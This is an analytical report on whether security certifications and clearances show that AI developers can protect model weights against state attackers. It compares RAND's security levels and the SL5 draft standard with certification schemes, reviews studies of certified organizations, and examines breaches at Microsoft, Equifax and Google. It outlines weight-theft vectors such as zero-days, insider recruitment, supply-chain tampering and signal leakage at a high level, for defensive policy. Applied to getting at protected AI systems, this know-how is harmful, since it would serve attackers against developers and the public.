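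A clearance governs access to government secrets, but the developer decides who can read its weights, and the clearance system doesn't require it to choose cleared people. In an invented example, 400 employees could copy the weights, 40 of them hold clearances, and vetting halves the chance that a foreign intelligence service will recruit any one person. If the employees are otherwise equally likely to be recruited, vetting those 40 lowers the expected number of recruits by only 5%. Vetting all 400 would halve it, but many AI researchers are foreign nationals who can't normally get a clearance.

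The developers' own statements mostly concern cleared employees who serve government customers. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, it promised that researchers with clearances would advise on AI safety. Under the February 2026 amendment described by The Intercept, OpenAI engineers will work alongside military users and can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. Engineers who work on classified systems there would need clearances. xAI offered national security customers support from "USG-cleared engineers", according to Mathews.

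Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to test whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Anthropic also describes itself as one of the first AI companies to deploy models on classified networks, at the national laboratories.

Cleared staff need access to the customer's secrets to do this work, but not to the developer's training cluster. An engineer who helps a combatant command may be unable to open the storage that holds the next model, while a colleague who administers that storage may never have applied for a clearance. A count of cleared employees would therefore mean little unless the developer also disclosed how many of the people with access to the weights had clearances.

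Cleared staff could still improve a developer's defenses by learning about threats in classified briefings. The 2025 agreements allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats, according to The Intercept. If officials used classified briefings to explain how a foreign intelligence service was attacking AI companies, only cleared employees could attend, and those on a developer's security team could act on the warning. This benefit is plausible but unconfirmed, because the briefings' stated purpose is to inform the development and release of technology.

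### Microsoft's digital escorts

A person can also be trustworthy but lack the skill to recognize an attack, which was a risk in how Microsoft maintained the Defense Department's cloud systems. The company used engineers based in China, although Pentagon rules state that "No Foreign persons may have" access to the department's most sensitive data. To keep the engineers from touching the systems directly, Microsoft assigned them "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who entered the engineers' commands.

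Many escorts knew much less about software than the engineers they supervised. These escorts could make sure that no foreigner logged in, but couldn't tell whether a long command repaired a server or opened a way into it. Whoever wrote the commands therefore had much of the practical control, even though only cleared people officially had access.

According to ProPublica, Microsoft had not told the Defense Department that it was using China-based engineers. Microsoft defended the program as "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations", which implies that the escorts were not the only safeguard. After ProPublica published its findings in July 2025, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for the department's work. The department opened an investigation, and officials said the practice could have compromised national security.

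An AI developer could make the same mistake by having a cleared but nontechnical manager approve requests to copy model weights. A reader who learns that cleared staff supervise access to a model should also ask whether those staff understand the requests they approve.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic had more visible signs of the Pentagon's trust than most developers. According to Goodwin, the military and other national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

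The change followed a failed negotiation, not a security breach. Anthropic would not extend its agreement to classified networks unless its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons applied, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. OpenAI reportedly finalized its own deal for classified networks on February 27, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The speed suggests the department did not start a long new examination of OpenAI's security, though it may have relied on earlier checks. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned them.

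Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other 2–1 (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

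The ruling concerns the risk of using Claude in the department's systems, not whether someone could steal the weights, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic has poor security.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, it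 could regain defense work without changing how it protects its weights.

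## Certified controls compared with what resisting a state attacker requires

Contracts and clearances provide little information about a developer's specific defenses. The standards behind the other credentials are more useful, because anyone can compare the controls they require with the methods state attackers use.

### How a state could take the weights

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights, in nine categories. The researchers included a method if they found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that remain secret. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protections. They rated eight methods infeasible for everyone from amateurs to crime syndicates but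 feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight.

States can break in through zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Baseline controls require a company to install fixes promptly, but that doesn't help when no fix exists. A capable criminal group may find a zero-day occasionally, while the best-resourced states keep a stock of them. RAND recommends assuming that some software will fail and putting other barriers behind it. Its benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

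An attacker can also go through the company's suppliers by tampering with equipment, planting code in software the company uses, or stealing its information from a vendor. Companies often check a supplier by reading its SOC 2 report, as METR does with AWS, but the report wouldn't reveal that a spy had altered a server before delivery.

Insiders are easier to recruit than many people assume. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign government and invent a purpose the employee shares. For example, if an employee thinks AI is advancing too quickly, the recruiter can present the theft as a way to slow it down. States also train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, and can gain influence over a company through an investment that looks innocent. An ordinary background check would probably miss all of this, because the employee may have a clean record.

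RAND lists seven kinds of physical attack, ranging from planting a small device to a military takeover. Some use cheap hardware, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others need specialists who can reconstruct secrets from the radio waves, electrical signals or sounds that equipment gives off. Protection against such leaks is called TEMPEST.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and criminals. They disagreed much more about states, especially about side-channel attacks (those that exploit leaked signals) and large stocks of zero-days. The scores could understate the threat, because many of the national security experts said most of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

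### What RAND's benchmarks add

Government standards appear in RAND's benchmarks for each of the three highest security levels, always as one item among many. SL3 includes SP 800-171 (the basis for the Defense Department's rules for contractors) and, eventually, CMMC Level 3. SL4 includes FedRAMP High. SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret information.

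The other items are less familiar to auditors. At SL3, the developer manages all copies of the weights centrally, on dedicated machines. Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. At SL4, the developer enforces the rules at the most critical points in hardware instead of trusting software. It also vets its investors and regularly tests its defenses by trying to steal its own weights. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and someone supervises every person who goes near them.

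A limit on how fast data can leave the weight servers is a good example of a measure that suits weights in particular. The limit works because the file is so large:

**time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound data rate**

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days, even if nobody noticed it. That rate still carries about 31,000 tokens of text per second (at 32 bits per token), which might be enough for a research team.

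A rate limit would not be enough for a popular chatbot. A service that sends out 10 million tokens per second needs about 320 megabits per second, and at that rate a thief could take the weights in 14 hours. A thief who hid the file in 1% of the traffic would need 58 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, others ineffective and very disruptive. Given these figures, both could be right, depending on whether the model serves the public.

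Some of the experts thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a developer whose CMMC Level 3 certification covered its model weights would be much closer to resisting a state attacker than the rest of this comparison implies.

### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public account of what SL5 would require is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that take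 years to prepare.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the control catalogue behind FedRAMP. Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for an organization to fill in, and an overlay fills in those blanks and adds guidance for a particular purpose. The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families. All come from SP 800-53 except an inventory of suppliers, which comes from a related NIST guide.

NIST's High baseline contains 370 controls, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. It already includes about half of the 43, such as staff screening, protection against tampering, and the isolation of important components. For these, the draft mostly makes an existing requirement stricter or more specific. The other half, including two-person approval and protection against leaked signals, are in the catalogue or the related guide but not in the baseline.

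The 43 controls add to the High baseline and could not replace it. Thiergart and colleagues expect a complete SL5 standard to include most controls from existing high-security baselines. They plan to build it on IL6, the Defense Department's level for Secret data, which incorporates FedRAMP High. They have not yet published a detailed mapping, so readers cannot tell from the draft exactly how far a FedRAMP High service falls short.

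#### Facilities

The developer would put its most sensitive systems in buildings based on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most closely guarded secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, windows are normally forbidden, and people enter through vestibules with interlocking doors. Shielded racks block radio signals from the machines that run protected models.

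Those machines form "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits the rate at which data can leave it. Staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

#### Hardware

A host computer normally manages AI chips, so an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the weights from the chips' memory. SL5 chips would block the host from that memory, encrypt the data they exchange with one another, run only code with an approved digital signature, and resist physical tampering.

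Chips on the market fall short of what resisting a state attacker requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the host's processor, and commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attack. A developer can't fix this by itself, because chipmakers have to design these protections into the silicon years in advance.

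#### Workforce

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. At least one of them must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

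Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state, and suggest that developers may need government help. They also list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, since under the draft a company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve its facilities. If developers adopted the standard in this form, a claim to meet SL5 would involve far stricter rules than a SOC 2 report but might have less outside checking.

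The draft is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its best models internally. It does not explain how to sell access to a model over the internet while meeting SL5. It is therefore hardest to apply to the commercial services that SOC 2 and FedRAMP assessors examine.

### Eight needs compared

The table compares eight measures from RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft with four rulebooks. "Requires" means a company can't comply without some version of the measure. "Permits" means the measure would help meet a broader requirement that weaker measures could also meet. "Silent" means the rulebook contains nothing specific on the subject.

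The FedRAMP column refers to the High baseline under the older Rev5 route. The SP 800-172 column refers to the 2021 edition of that document, a NIST supplement to SP 800-171 for protecting especially valuable government information.

| Need | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP High | SP 800-172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, centrally managed copies of the weights | Permits | Permits | Permits | Silent |
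| Two people approve operations on the weights | Permits | Permits | Permits | Requires two-person approval for critical operations |
| Hardware limit on how fast data can leave | Permits | Permits | Requires steps to prevent data theft, but no rate limit | Permits |
| Physically isolated network for the weights | Permits | Permits | Requires isolation of chosen components, but not an air gap | Requires isolation, physical or logical |
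| AI chips that block access by the host computer | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Vetting designed to catch foreign recruitment | Permits | Permits | Requires screening, but not of this kind | Requires enhanced screening, at a depth the organization chooses |
| Shielding against leaked signals | Silent | Permits | Silent | Silent |
| Testing by a team as capable as a state | Permits | Permits | Requires penetration tests and red-team exercises, but not at this level | Requires expert penetration tests, but not at this level |

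SOC 2 and ISO 27001 require none of the eight, but both allow a developer to include most of them. A developer could rate-limit its weight servers, describe the limit as one of its controls, and ask a SOC 2 auditor to test it. A report with that test would be much better evidence about protection against weight theft than an ordinary SOC 2 report, but outsiders who see only the badge can't tell which kind of report the developer has.

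FedRAMP High and SP 800-172 are stricter, but only for the systems they apply to, which may not include the storage that holds the next model.

### The wrong asset, opponent and test

SOC 2 reports usually concern promises to customers, and FedRAMP and SP 800-172 protect the government's information. A developer can widen the scope of its own audits to include weights, which would be a relatively cheap improvement. But controls designed for customer data may not be the best ones for weights. Weights fill terabytes, so a limit on how fast data can leave would slow their theft, but it does little to protect a short list of passwords. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require flexible access to the full file, so those uses can go through an interface that never releases it, while support staff may need to open customers' records all day. A company that designs its security around customer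 data may therefore miss these two defenses, which suit weights best.

The baselines were also designed for a weaker opponent. FedRAMP rates a service High when a security failure could do severe harm, and the rating does not indicate what kind of attacker the service can resist. In the 2013 edition of SP 800-53, NIST listed insider threats and advanced persistent threats among the situations that its baselines did not specifically address. Advanced persistent threats are skilled and patient attackers, often states, that stay in a network for a long time. Many of the High controls would still slow such an attacker down, but an organization that adds nothing to the baseline is relying on a set of controls that NIST did not design to resist a determined state.

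Finally, an assessor usually establishes that a control exists and works as described, not that it would survive a serious attack. Assessors do use penetration tests, but these involve far less effort than a state operation. For example, four testers working on a system for three weeks spend 12 person-weeks. A standard state operation on RAND's scale involves 100 people for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 400 times as much. The testers may save time because the company gives them documents and accounts, but not enough to make up the difference.

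Mitch and colleagues describe independent evaluations of the scanning tools that check whether merchants meet the payment card industry's security standard. Some scanners did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and some organizations received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses. A certification scheme that can miss publicly known flaws cannot be relied on to find zero-days.

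RAND's benchmarks are meant to test resistance directly. At SL3, a well-funded elite team from outside the company receives the system's design and code and tests what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers have experience with intelligence agencies, and the company makes automated and manual attempts to copy the weights out. If such a team tried and failed to break in, that would be stronger evidence of resistance to a state attacker than any number of access reviews, though a real intelligence service might know techniques that the testers don't.

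### Harder controls on the same list

A defender of the existing frameworks could reply that the problem is organizations choosing controls that don't suit the threats they face. SP 800-53 already contains controls for two-person approval, signal leakage, hardware-enforced separation and the prevention of data theft. NIST's Ron Ross, who co-wrote its guide to the baselines, compared choosing controls to "building a car from parts that fit the driving conditions you expect".

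SP 800-172 supports this reply, because NIST wrote it specifically to counter advanced persistent threats. Its 35 enhanced requirements include a security operations center, active searches for hidden intruders, and measures to mislead attackers. NIST doesn't expect every organization to adopt all 35, and agencies choose the ones they need. The Defense Department chose 24 for CMMC Level 3 but left out two-person approval and enhanced personnel screening, two of the most useful requirements against an insider who wants to copy model weights.

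The reply is largely right about the rules, since the SL5 draft consists almost entirely of controls from SP 800-53. It uses that catalogue partly to make adoption easier for organizations that already use it. But how much a control requires depends on its details. For example, NIST's text requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to run tests as often as it decides. A company could respond with ordinary monitoring software and an annual test. Under the SL5 draft, the same control requires a hardware limit low enough to make theft of the weights impractical even if nobody detects the attempt.

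But a credential shows only that a company met the baseline it was assessed against. The harder controls elsewhere in the catalogue count as evidence only if the company adopted them for its weights and someone verified that it had. NIST's work on AI doesn't yet fill this gap. NIST is developing overlays of SP 800-53 controls for AI systems, which it says are voluntary, under a project now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organization has already implemented the Moderate baseline, not the High one, although NIST asked for comments on that assumption.

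Choosing better controls would not be enough either. SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent of the building rules in the SL5 draft, and a company would need chips that nobody makes. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt or hijack a model, but they concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

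### Where experts place the developers

Few experts have publicly estimated the security level that developers have reached. In a talk on May 30, 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, put most frontier developers at about the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, but some others were at "a much lower security point".

The estimate comes from someone who works closely with developers' security teams, and developers don't publish anything that would replace it. But it is one person's judgment, and she did not explain how she reached it. She also heads a group that campaigns for better security, which gives her some reason to emphasize the shortfall. The estimate is more than eighteen months old, and both developers and attackers may have improved since then.

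A later, vaguer assessment by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2026 concerns algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to protect than weights because they exist in conversations and people's memories. They wrote that the measures at the lower levels resemble industry best practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them, but that the top two levels would require major sacrifices and perhaps government support.

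These judgments fit the comparison of controls. SL2 consists of industry fundamentals, which audits cover fairly well, and the measures that audits leave out start to matter at SL3. Thiergart's range is also a reason not to read too much into a credential, because she saw differences of perhaps two security levels between major developers, nearly all of which advertise a SOC 2 report.

In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues asked what kind of regime could make AI developers secure. They reviewed US security regimes for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The text refers to seven regimes, but a table lists eight, including FedRAMP and the defense contracting clause. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

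They then compared three hypothetical compliance regimes and a fourth option, voluntary cooperation between companies and the government.

| Approach | Security achieved | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits |
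| Voluntary cooperation | Low | None imposed |

Of the four regimes, only the mandatory one is credited with defending against states, and only it would impose government penetration tests. It would therefore do the most to correct both the choice of test and the choice of attacker to defend against. Voluntary cooperation could give developers more access to such tests, but they would not have to use it. The mandatory regime would be expensive for the industry and would need a new law.

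Mitch and colleagues rated federal-use authorization "medium" with an extension of FedRAMP in mind, one that would examine AI developers themselves. The current program examines cloud services and might deserve a lower rating. But the researchers marked the approach down partly because developers could opt out. Opting out reduces security across the industry but has little bearing on the security of a developer that takes part and passes, so a company with a demanding authorization could be considerably more secure than "medium" suggests.

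The ratings are also judgments rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The team acknowledges that there was too little public data on how secure regulated organizations actually are to conclude firmly which regimes work best.

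## Statistical studies of certification and breaches

Mitch and colleagues at RAND had to rely on judgment to rank security regimes because there is so little public data on how secure the organizations under them are. A direct test of certification would follow many certified and uncertified organizations over the same years and count the breaches in each group. Most researchers have instead had to measure something close to a breach, such as a security flaw, a harmful website or an insurance claim.

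### Seals that bad websites wanted

In the 2000s many websites displayed "trust" seals to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that used automated systems to test sites by signing up for their emails and installing their programs. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

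These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the companies that most want a certificate are often those that least deserve it. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies are strong on security and half are weak. Customers already trust the strong ones, so only 30% of them (150) apply for a certificate, compared with 60% of the weak ones (300). The certifier rejects 54 applicants, or 12%, all of them weak. That leaves 150 strong and 246 weak certificate holders, so a holder has a 38% chance of being strong, compared with 50% for a company picked at random from the original 1,000. If the certifier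 instead rejected 80% of the weak applicants, only 60 of them would get through, and a holder's chance of being strong would be 71%.

The 12% in this example is the failure rate that TRUSTe (2006) gave when it disputed an early version of Edelman's study. TRUSTe called its process rigorous and said that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Even if this is true, a bad site can improve and still be worse than average.

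BBBOnLine, a rival issuer, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference from other sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones for its privacy seal, so such close examination may have been hard to sustain on a large scale.

A seal can also become less reliable over time. Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 28 member sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although he had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior. Good early members had given the seal a reputation that worse sites could then exploit.

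The study's main weakness is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam, spyware and similar nuisances, not breaches, and TRUSTe's rules didn't prohibit most of these nuisances. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The mechanism is still a reason for caution about unfamiliar companies, because an unknown start-up gains more from a SOC 2 badge than Google does. It matters less among frontier developers, because nearly all of them hold a SOC 2 report regardless of how good their security is.

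### Certificates for a shop full of flaws

Online shops that take payment cards must show their banks that they meet the card industry's security standard. Most do this by completing a questionnaire about their own security and having a commercial service scan their site remotely. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested these services by building a fake shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. The researchers fixed only what each service required, then asked it to scan again.

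| Scanning service | Price | On the industry's approved list | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same technology) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

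All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even the best one missed that the shop sent sensitive information unencrypted and that an attacker could manipulate its database through the login page. Four of the six detected that the database was open to the internet and certified the shop anyway. Mitch and colleagues repeat this study's criticism of payment-card scanners, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

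The researchers then checked 1,203 real shops and found at least one disqualifying flaw in 86% of them. The most common was a failure to verify scripts loaded from other sites, so the 86% figure is less serious than it sounds. About 14% of the shops sent sensitive information unencrypted, and 9% ran remote-access software with known vulnerabilities.

Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the real shops had passed their scans, and they didn't measure whether flawed shops suffered more breaches. They also didn't test the on-site audits that large merchants undergo. An automated scan costing $250 is a much weaker check than a year-long SOC 2 examination, so the study's failure rates don't apply to SOC 2. But the experiment shows that a certificate holder may break the certificate's rules, even those an examiner could easily check.

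Health care has a similar problem. According to Mitch and colleagues, the US health department's inspector general found in 2024 that audits under HIPAA, the law protecting patients' data, were too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic records. The number of investigators had fallen by 30% since 2010 while incidents and complaints rose. These findings are evidence of weak checking, but they don't show whether organizations that complied had fewer breaches than those that didn't.

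### Fewer insurance claims

The strongest evidence for certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme the UK government launched in 2014. It covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself and a certifier reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems.

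Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 insurance data from the National Cyber Security Centre showing that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organizations with the same insurance policy. A minister put the reduction at 92% in a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary.

This is a large difference. If weak security caused all the claims, a certified organization would be one-fifth as likely to be weak as an uncertified one. For example, if 80% of uncertified organizations were weak, 16% of certified ones would be. In the report's earlier example, two-thirds of the holders of the scarce credential, which had a likelihood ratio of 2, were weak.

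The real effect is probably smaller than 80%. Pye Tait Consulting does not report how many policies or claims the figure is based on, and gives no indication that it was adjusted for organizations' size or industry. Better-run organizations may also be more likely to seek a certificate. The Record reported that fewer than 1% of eligible UK organizations had one, so holders may be unusual in many ways. In a survey, certificate holders said they would have put most of the controls in place anyway.

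The certificate may not cause the lower claim rate, so that objection is serious for a company deciding whether to pay for certification, but less so for an outsider who only wants to know whether a holder is secure. If only careful organizations seek certificates, a certificate is good evidence of care even if the certification process changed nothing. Selection also isn't the whole explanation, since 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it.

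There is also evidence that the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study which found that the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of the vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. One large business said that it noticed 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported life because of certification. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, thought it already met about 90% of the requirements, but the outside assessment for the Plus certificate found further faults.

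The opinion survey is weaker evidence. It compared 606 current and former holders with 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organizations without certificates were similarly confident about their security. Among holders that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell.

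The survey also includes a rare comparison with ISO 27001. Of 53 organizations that held an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of Cyber Essentials' five sets of controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result is consistent with ISO 27001's rules, which let a company choose its controls.

The favorable findings are therefore good evidence that baseline controls prevent common attacks. They support treating a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of security only to the extent that its holder actually runs similar controls. A company that patches as slowly as QuesTek did can't expect the same benefit, even with an auditor's report.

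### Why breach counts mislead

Studies that count breaches directly, rather than insurance claims, are hard to interpret because breaches also affect who adopts security controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium-sized and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year. Organizations that had suffered a harmful incident by their first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to the Cyber Essentials controls by the second. They were also more likely to report a later harmful incident (57%, compared with 16% of those that had reported no incident at first). A researcher who looked only at the second interview could wrongly conclude that the controls make incidents more likely.

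Company size causes a similar problem. In the 2025 interviews, 24% of large businesses said they followed ISO 27001, compared with 16% of medium-sized ones. Large businesses also reported more unauthorized access by their own staff (14% compared with 5%). A comparison that ignored size could make ISO 27001 look harmful because large companies have more employees and more systems to attack.

Certified companies may also notice and report more of their breaches, since many standards require logging and incident response. Suppose 50 of 1,000 certified companies are breached and 80% of them discover it, while 100 of 1,000 uncertified companies are breached and only 30% discover it. A researcher would count 40 breaches at certified companies and 30 at uncertified ones, even though the certified companies were breached half as often. Companies that don't report breaches they find distort the count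 further. Pye Tait Consulting gave under-reporting as one reason for not using successful attacks to measure the scheme's effect.

Theft by a state is the hardest kind to count. A criminal who encrypts a company's files has to make contact to collect a ransom, but a spy who copies model weights gains most if nobody finds out. The company still has its own copy and its service keeps running, so it has no reason to make an insurance claim. A developer could therefore look secure in the insurance data even if a foreign intelligence service had stolen its most valuable model.

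### From common crime to states

Even perfect data on common cybercrime would be a poor guide to state attacks. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop attackers with readily available tools, whom the National Cyber Security Centre compares to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked". Such attackers can move on to another target if they fail. A state that wants one developer's weights has no equally good alternative target, and it can keep trying.

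Controls that greatly reduce a company's insurance claims can barely delay a state that keeps trying. If the controls stop 80% of attempts, a criminal who tries once and moves on has a 20% chance of success. A state that tries ten different methods, each with an independent 20% chance, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

States' methods also differ from those of ordinary criminals. The studies of Cyber Essentials tested its controls against known vulnerabilities, not against zero-days or recruited insiders. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that the scheme does not address "more advanced, targeted attacks". Basic controls still help because they force a state to use its scarcer methods, but a lower rate of ordinary crime doesn't show how often those methods fail.

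### Too few developers to compare

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying only frontier developers, but there are too few of them. Of the six compared earlier, all but Meta advertise a relevant SOC 2 report. If one of the six had its weights stolen, the chance that it was Meta would be one in six even if SOC 2 made no difference.

Comparing thefts at certified and uncertified developers would show little even if the two groups were the same size. If three developers held a credential and three didn't, the clearest possible result would be thefts at all three without it and none at the others. This would happen by chance one time in 20 if three thefts were equally likely to hit any three of the six, which only just reaches the threshold that researchers commonly use for statistical significance. If a certified developer had also suffered a theft that nobody discovered,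 the result would no longer be significant.

Studying the same developers for longer would add some information, but ten years of records from six companies are not equivalent to records from 60 companies, because a developer with a careless culture may remain careless every year, and its models and defenses will change over that time. Adding banks or software companies would enlarge the sample, but few of them have a single file that a state would want as much as an AI developer's model weights. A single breach can show that a state is able to breach a certified organization, but not how often this happens.

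## Certified organizations that state attackers and insiders breached

Investigators have reconstructed a few breaches of certified organizations in enough detail to show how the thieves got past the controls. The best documented include two state attacks on Microsoft, the theft of consumer records from the credit bureau Equifax, and an engineer's theft of AI secrets from Google.

| Breach | Credential at the time | Did it cover the breached system? | How long it lasted | Who was responsible |
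|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | FedRAMP authorization | Government mailboxes: yes. The source of the stolen key: unclear | At least six weeks | Hackers linked to the Chinese government |
| Microsoft's corporate systems, 2023–24 | FedRAMP authorizations for government cloud services | Probably not | At least seven weeks | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Equifax, 2017 | ISO 27001, SOC 2 Type 2 and others | Unclear, but the certifier had approved the process that failed | 11 weeks of copying data | Four members of China's military, according to US prosecutors |
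| Google, 2022–23 | ISO 27001 | Unclear | About a year | An employee, Linwei Ding |

### The key to Microsoft's mailboxes

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, which is data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and read other people's mail without their passwords.

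In 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558 broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had intended the key only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how its software checked tokens made the key work on organizations' accounts too. With both the key and the flaw, the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that the government had set up to study major incidents.

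The hackers were selective, breaking into accounts at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

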